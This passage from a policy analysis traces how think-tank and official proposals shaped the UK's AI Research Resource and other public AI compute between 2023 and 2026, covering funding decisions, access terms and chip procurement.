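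They sorted public compute into four types. Some governments build general-purpose supercomputers, as the US Department of Energy does. These can serve many sciences, but a poor choice of hardware limits them. Some interviewees thought ARCHER2, which has only CPUs, had been the "wrong bet". Other governments build machines for AI, such as the AIRR, which suit AI researchers but channel money to a handful of chip companies. China supports networks of smaller data centres. This approach could bring in more suppliers, but nobody has yet tried it on a national scale with very large investments. India subsidises the use of commercial chips, which lets users choose their hardware but may do little more than enrich companies that already dominate the market.

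Davies and Vipra found that most researchers and start-ups mainly need small clusters of GPUs for development work, along with software and technical help. This was their most awkward finding for advocates of scale. The evidence for it is thin, because they did not survey users or count their computing jobs, and none of the interviewees they named was listed as working for a start-up. But several interviewees ran or oversaw public supercomputers, including Simon McIntosh-Smith at Bristol and Mark Parsons at Edinburgh, so they were in a good position to know what users need. If the finding is right, the AIRR's small awards matter more to most users than its total size, and few users would ever reach a tier with heavy checks.

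Davies and Vipra made 12 recommendations. To limit lobbying, they wanted independent bodies with members from universities, civil society and smaller firms to oversee public compute and allocate it by published criteria. They also suggested a waiting period before officials could join companies they had dealt with. The Future of Compute Review's panel would not have met their standard of independence, because all five members came from organisations with a stake in compute.

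Davies and Vipra suggested requiring researchers to publish their findings and share the models they train, while letting them sell products based on this work. They thought safety testing might be a condition too. They regarded releasing models as the normal way to give the public something in return, but Heim and Anderljung wanted to keep some models behind an API because no one can control a model after its release. The AIRR could satisfy both groups by expecting small projects to share their models and allowing reviewers to make exceptions for dangerous ones. Davies and Vipra acknowledged that specific mechanisms were "underdeveloped" and that research funders, universities and regulators held many of the necessary powers.

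Their energy proposals included a review of how AI affects demand from data centres, and rules requiring suppliers and users to report their consumption. They wrongly presented Microsoft's annual water use of 7.8 million cubic metres as similar to the 7.4 cubic kilometres in Loch Ness, which is nearly a thousand times as much. The government's own figures are a better argument for a review. Its *Compute Evidence Annex* at first put emissions from AI compute at no more than 0.142 million tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2035. A later version gave a range of 34 to 123 million tonnes over ten years. The two estimates use different bases, but even if the first referred to a single year, the top of the later range averages more than 80 times as much per year.

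### Common Wealth and public ownership

Common Wealth goes further than the Ada Lovelace Institute. According to Davies and Vipra, it believes the public should own AI itself, not just what AI produces, so that people can decide how it develops. Common Wealth's *Take Back the Future* (2024) began a programme of work on the market power of the largest technology companies.

Eleanor Shearer of Common Wealth, who once worked for the Tony Blair Institute, applied the argument to public infrastructure in *Code Dependency*, an article with Davies (Shearer and Davies, 2026). The article is dated June 2026 but deals with Labour's first months in office. Shearer and Davies proposed that companies using government compute or data might have to give the state an ownership stake, share their private datasets or release their models openly. They doubted that British ownership alone would help, because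 a British company that pursued the same profits in the same way could behave much like an American one, or could sell itself to one, as DeepMind did to Google.

An ownership stake makes sense only for large awards. At £2 per GPU-hour, a round figure for commercial rental, the 20,000 hours open to a small company under the Rapid Access route would be worth £40,000. Legal fees for negotiating a stake could use up much of that, and a start-up might prefer to rent computing time commercially. An award of 1.4 million hours would be worth £2.8 million, comparable to an early investment in a technology company, for which a private investor would expect shares. Davies and Vipra found that governments rarely ask for equity or a share of profits, partly because most public compute goes to basic research with no product to sell.

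More recent papers listed by Common Wealth are about venture capital and relations between American technology companies and the US government. None has the AIRR in its title.

### Buying from Nvidia

Nvidia supplies all of Isambard-AI's chips, as well as CUDA, the software that programmers need to use them. Davies and Vipra accepted that most countries have almost no chance of making their own advanced chips soon. They proposed that public facilities reserve some capacity for testing hardware from smaller firms, and that regulators consider requiring Nvidia to open CUDA to others on fair terms. Some of their interviewees said that a government weakens its bargaining position when it asks specifically for AI hardware, because so few companies can supply it.

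Britain would have little bargaining power. Isambard-AI's total cost of £225 million was about 0.2 per cent of Nvidia's revenue in the year before the machine opened. Cambridge has shown that a public buyer can avoid Nvidia, by installing Intel chips in Dawn and working with AMD, but both companies are also American. A public machine does reduce dependence on cloud companies, which vouchers would not do.

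Other researchers have since made similar criticisms of British policy as a whole. After the government announced a compute deal with Nvidia, Turobov's *What does AI sovereignty for the UK involve?* (2025) warned against relying too heavily on American firms. In 2026, the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament* reported that overseas companies own or control much of the compute in Britain. The AIRR is a small exception to this overseas ownership and control.

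In July 2026 Chatham House proposed that Britain aim to control enough computing power to run critical AI services, and commit any surplus to uses that include start-ups and universities. The academics whom the AIRR now serves would therefore come after critical services.

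## Which proposals became government policy

The government accepted the review's case for both computers in the Budget of 15 March 2023, nine days after the panel reported, and promised about £900 million for an exascale machine and the AIRR. The AIRR's share began at £100 million and rose to £300 million that November, when Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety. Ministers chose Edinburgh as the site for the exascale computer, and in the Autumn Statement they promised another £500 million for AI computing over two years.

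### The cancellation of 2024

Labour won the general election of July 2024, and on 2 August the new government cancelled £1.3 billion of the promised spending, including £800 million for the Edinburgh supercomputer and £500 million for expanding the AIRR. Isambard-AI and Dawn were already funded and went ahead. Labour said the Conservatives had announced the spending without budgeting for it, which the Conservatives denied.

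The Labour government cut funding for the Edinburgh supercomputer even though the Tony Blair Institute, whose founder had led the Labour Party for 13 years, had been asking for more compute for 18 months. The University of Edinburgh had already spent £31 million on a building for the supercomputer. techUK warned that Britain would lose out to other countries unless ministers produced new plans quickly.

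But ministers had not turned against public compute. A week before the cancellation, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, had asked Matt Clifford to write a national plan for AI. Clifford, a technology investor, chaired ARIA, a government agency that funds high-risk research.

### Twentyfold by 2030

The *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, Clifford's report for the UK government, recommended on 13 January 2025 that the AIRR grow at least twentyfold by 2030. Ministers accepted the target the same day. Clifford considered exascale computing outside his remit but urged ministers to decide on it soon.

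Clifford explained the twentyfold figure in two footnotes. In one, he forecast that a pound spent on GPUs would buy eight times as much computing by 2030, so the expansion would require only about two and a half times the money. In the other, he assumed that AI's need for compute would keep growing fourfold a year, or 1,024-fold over five years. A twentyfold expansion would cover little more than the first two years of that growth. Clifford wrote that Britain had to "run to stand still", but on his assumption the AIRR would meet about a fiftieth as large a share of the need in 2030 as in 2025.

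The target looks better when compared with British demand. In the study that Salmon reports, Technopolis expects the UK's use of AI compute to rise from 33–40 billion GPU-hours a year to 1.1 trillion by 2031. Demand would then be roughly thirty times as large, so an AIRR twenty times as large would meet about two-thirds of the share it meets now.

In the Spending Review of June 2025, the UK government committed up to £2 billion by 2030, and the *UK Compute Roadmap* gave the details a month later. More than £1 billion would expand the AIRR from 21 to 420 "AI exaflops", and up to £750 million would pay for a new national supercomputer in Edinburgh, £50 million less than the funding Labour had cancelled in August 2024. The supercomputer was to start work in 2027 and rank among the world's five most powerful. This did not commit the government to an exascale machine, because the computer in fifth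 place in June 2025 had 0.56 exaflops.

Measuring computing power in "AI exaflops" gives generous figures. Nvidia's highest rating for the GPU in Isambard-AI is just under 4 petaflops, for 8-bit work under favourable conditions, so the machine's 5,448 GPUs come to about 21 exaflops. Officials did not say what precision they would use in 2030. Newer chips are faster still at 4 bits, and counting at that precision would bring the target closer without any extra hardware.

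The roadmap also guaranteed AIRR capacity to the AI Security Institute and to a new Sovereign AI Unit. Clifford had proposed the unit to give Britain a stake in leading AI companies, and it had up to £500 million. Its first projects included £8 million for a public dataset on how drug-like molecules bind to proteins, and partnerships with the AI companies Anthropic and Cohere. For other users, officials said they would favour "big bets over small wins". The review panel, by contrast, had wanted some chips for every AI researcher, and Davies and Vipra had found that most users need small clusters.

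### The measures of 2026

In January 2026 ministers announced £36 million to increase Cambridge's supercomputing capacity sixfold before the summer, according to the UK government's *£36 million government investment into AI supercomputer in Cambridge*. DSIT contributed £16 million and UKRI £20 million, according to Varsity's *Gov grants £36m to Cambridge supercomputer*. The new chips are AMD's MI355X, according to insideHPC's *UK Invests £36M in AMD-Powered Supercomputer at the Univ. of Cambridge* (2026).

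On 8 June the UK government made a much bigger announcement, *A decisive shift to power British AI*, which set out £1.1 billion for AI hardware, including £750 million for another AIRR supercomputer due in 2030. Ministers called this money new, but the roadmap had already provisionally set aside about £750 million for expanding the AIRR from 2027, and the two sums are probably largely the same money.

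Chips account for £400 million of the £750 million. Within that £400 million, the government's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) raised an "advance market commitment" from £100 million to £150 million. This was a binding promise to buy a new kind of chip for running trained models, which was not yet on sale, if it met an agreed specification.

The first part of the machine should open in early 2028 and the rest in 2029–30, drawing 20 to 30 megawatts in total, according to the UK government's *Expression of interest AIRR heterogeneous supercomputer host site selection*. That is four to six times Isambard-AI's power use. Clifford expected chips in 2030 to need a quarter of the electricity for the same work. If he is right, the new machine would have 16 to 24 times Isambard-AI's capacity. The twentyfold target is therefore physically plausible, though it depends heavily on this one project.

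The Edinburgh project was further behind. The government had planned to switch the machine on in early 2027, but in June 2026 it had still not opened the tender. Suppliers estimated that the machine would take 18 months to get running once a contract was signed, so even a contract signed at the end of 2026 would mean a start in mid-2028.

In July the UK government's *Cloud access call* offered about 20 small companies credits to rent computing power from commercial clouds, worth up to £400,000 each and £8 million in total. At £2 per GPU-hour, a full award would buy 200,000 hours, ten times the limit of the Rapid Access route. Companies had one week to apply, and officials planned to hold a ballot if too many applied.

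Andy Burnham succeeded Keir Starmer as prime minister in 2026, and a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade took over the AIRR from DSIT. The new government has kept the programme. In December it awarded contracts worth £146.8 million, nearly all of the advance commitment, to three British chip companies, Fractile, OLIX and Lumai, according to the UK government's *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million* (2026). The Starmer government had promised the awards for the summer. The Sovereign AI fund has also invested in Fractile and OLIX, so the state is now a shareholder in those two companies and one of their first customers.

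### Proposals and outcomes

| Proposal | Who made it | Position in December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3,000 accelerators by summer 2023 | Future of Compute Review, 2023 | 6,472 in the first two machines, fully open in July 2025 | Adopted late |
| 30,000 accelerators | Tony Blair Institute, June 2023 | About a fifth of that number in the first two machines | Not adopted |
| Exascale within a year | Tony Blair Institute, June 2023 | Funded, cancelled and replaced by a later plan; no machine yet | Not adopted |
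| Access to companies' models through the AIRR | GovAI and others, 2022–23; Tony Blair Institute, 2023 | The access routes offer computing time only | Not adopted |
| A public body to develop sovereign AI | Blair and Hague, February 2023 | The Sovereign AI Unit invests in companies and research | Partly adopted |
| BritGPT | Labour for the Long Term, 2023 | No national chatbot; two publicly funded university laboratories | Not adopted |
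| Tiered access | CLTR and GovAI, 2022; joint response, 2023 | More checks on larger awards, mostly technical | Partly adopted |
| Conditions on users | Tony Blair Institute, 2023; Ada Lovelace Institute and Common Wealth, 2024–26 | Users must share results, but the state takes no stake | Partly adopted |
| Independent oversight | Ada Lovelace Institute, 2025 | Outside experts judge some applications; the ministry keeps control | Not adopted |
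| Space for smaller chip companies | Ada Lovelace Institute, 2025 | £146.8 million of contracts | Adopted |

The label "late" in the first row is harsh, because the panel's deadline was only a few months after its report and London Economics called the speed of the AIRR's set-up "remarkable" by the standards of government infrastructure. But the panel had also proposed renting computing power to cover the gap, and the government did not try that until three years later.

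The laboratories in the BritGPT row opened in June 2026, when UKRI announced £60 million for one led by University College London and another led by Oxford. The first will work on open-source AI that runs on widely available hardware, and the second on ways for AI to learn without vast central computers. Together they will cost about 0.5 per cent of what Labour for the Long Term wanted to spend on its cloud and model. Their purpose is closer to that of the open-source laboratory the Tony Blair Institute proposed three months earlier.

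### What the access rules require

The University of Bristol's *Access Terms* require everyone who uses Isambard-AI to share the useful results of their research with the public and with others who could benefit. Users must not do the research for private or commercial gain. Bristol can ask for information about their work and suspend them if they appear to break the rules. The terms give Davies and Vipra much of what they wanted on the publication of results, although Bristol does not say whether a trained model counts as a result that users must share.

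The ban on commercial gain is hard to reconcile with the Rapid Access route, which exists to help companies develop products. Officials may do so by limiting the route to work done before a product goes on sale. But start-ups nearly always do research in the hope of making money from it, so the rule as written would exclude most of the companies invited to apply.

The terms also do little to secure the public a share of the value created. The University of Bristol's *Schedule 1*, an extract from UKRI's grant conditions, lets whoever produces intellectual property on the machine keep it unless they agree otherwise. Users must tell the public what they found, but they don't have to hand over shares, royalties or private datasets. Another clause makes Bristol and UKRI responsible for getting approval for work that raises ethical issues. This clause covers building and running the supercomputer.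 It doesn't provide safety oversight of users' own research projects, which the definitions expressly exclude.

Larger awards come with more checks. UKRI releases the full hours of an Innovator award only after a team has shown, through an earlier Gateway project or during a trial month, that its use of the machine is "feasible and scalable". This keeps bad software from wasting expensive computing time, but it isn't meant to protect the public from a dangerous model.

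The UK government's *AIRR Compute Opportunity* (2025), a larger call for awards of 200,000 to 1 million GPU-hours, came closer to what Whittlestone and colleagues proposed. It promised a panel of independent scientists and computing experts, and its four criteria included ethical or responsible research. It did not mention testing models before release. The June 2026 call, which offered up to 1.4 million hours, used distributed peer review, in which applicants assess one another's proposals. So the largest awards did not get the most independent scrutiny, which a system of tiers would have given them.

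No independent body oversees the whole resource. The AI Security Institute and the Sovereign AI Unit each decide who uses the share reserved for it. In June, ministers doubled the compute available to companies backed by the unit's fund. Officials ran the cloud call themselves.

### Counting the chips

The first two machines have 2.2 times as many accelerators as the review panel requested and 22 per cent of the number the Tony Blair Institute wanted. Most of them are much faster than the A100. Nvidia rates the GPU in Isambard-AI at about 990 teraflops for 16-bit work, 3.2 times the A100's 312, and Intel rates the chips in Dawn at about 830, or 2.7 times. In A100s, the two machines are therefore worth:

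5,448 × 990/312 + 1,024 × 830/312 ≈ 17,300 + 2,700 = 20,000.

By this measure, the government delivered nearly seven times what the panel requested and two-thirds of what the institute did. That is too generous to the government, because anyone buying top-specification chips in mid-2023 would have chosen Nvidia's H100, which is from the same generation as the GPUs in Isambard-AI. An AIRR with 30,000 H100s would have been almost five times as powerful as the one Britain got. The simple count, by which the government delivered about a fifth of what the institute proposed, is a fairer comparison.

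The delay also matters because, if frontier models grew sixteenfold in two years as the institute assumed, 20,000 A100s in July 2025 were equivalent, relative to the frontier, to 1,250 in July 2023. The panel had wanted more than twice that many by summer 2023.

The promised expansion is far larger than anything the institute asked for in 2023. Twenty times Isambard-AI's present speed would equal about 350,000 A100s, if officials measure speed at the same numerical precision. But the expansion is promised by 2030, seven years after the institute made its proposal.

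### Who influenced the decisions

An advocate has a good claim to have influenced a decision if they made the proposal first, ministers repeated a distinctive number or phrase from it, and nobody else was asking for the same thing. Few of the proposals in the table meet all three conditions.

The first AIRR followed an official review rather than a think tank's proposal. The Tony Blair Institute called for a bigger AIRR five months before ministers tripled its budget in November 2023, but ministers never adopted the institute's figure of 30,000, and universities and technology companies also wanted more capacity. The twentyfold target came from Clifford, who used different reasoning. His plan cites the institute only once, to support a recommendation on recruiting and paying technical specialists in the civil service, and that citation is better evidence of the institute's influence than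 anything he wrote about compute.

The institute has a stronger claim to have influenced policy on sovereign AI. In April 2023, two months after Blair and Hague's first paper, ministers announced £100 million for a taskforce on large AI models and spoke of building sovereign capability for public services. The timing and language are consistent with the paper's influence, but ChatGPT had appeared the previous November, and officials in many countries were asking similar questions. The taskforce later became the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. That body resembles Sentinel, the laboratory that Macon-Cooney and colleagues proposed in June 2023, but the taskforce already existed by then.

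The dates suggest that the Ada Lovelace Institute did not influence the conditions on users. Bristol's grant terms use an earlier name for the taskforce, with a note that the name changed after UKRI drafted them. That happened in November 2023, so UKRI had written the rule on sharing results at least five months before the institute and Common Wealth published their joint post. On smaller chip companies, Clifford had recommended in January 2025 that national supercomputers set aside space for new hardware. The hardware plan also cites advice on building a British chip-design industry from the Council for Science and Technology, which advises the prime minister.

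The safety researchers may have had some influence, since Whittlestone and colleagues had asked in 2022 for more compute for academics working on safety, and the same grant terms put AI safety research first among Isambard-AI's purposes. The taskforce is at least as likely an explanation, because it was inside the government and needed the machine for its own work. The idea of tiered access probably had little influence on UKRI's trial period for large awards, because supercomputer centres commonly ask users to show that their software runs well before giving them a lot of time.

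Other advocates had better access to ministers than most think tanks did. techUK had a seat on the review panel, and its chief executive, Julian David, praised the roadmap in the UK government press release *Engines of AI primed to accelerate new breakthroughs*. The release also quoted the principal of Edinburgh University, which stood to receive up to £750 million, and the founder of Fractile, which won a government contract 17 months later. The University of Bristol also had an interest, and its guest article *UK Sovereign AI* argued in June 2026 that a country that rents AI from abroad leaves someone else holding "the off switch". This does not prove that universities or companies got their way by lobbying, but they had at least as much opportunity as the think tanks and more money at stake.

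Clifford's influence is the easiest to trace. Ministers commissioned his report, accepted the figure he recommended, and committed more than £1 billion to it six months later. Officials and the Treasury also had influence because they decided when the money would arrive, and the 2024 cancellation shows that they could overrule everyone else.

The people involved often knew one another. Macon-Cooney and colleagues thanked staff from the Ada Lovelace Institute and CLTR in their June 2023 report. Jade Leung, who helped found GovAI, later became chief technology officer of the AI Security Institute and then the prime minister's AI adviser, but she had left GovAI before it sent its evidence to the review. Ideas could have reached the government through such links, but the links don't prove that they did. Davies and Vipra also interviewed a DSIT official for *Computing Commons*, so some of their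 recommendations may have started inside the ministry.
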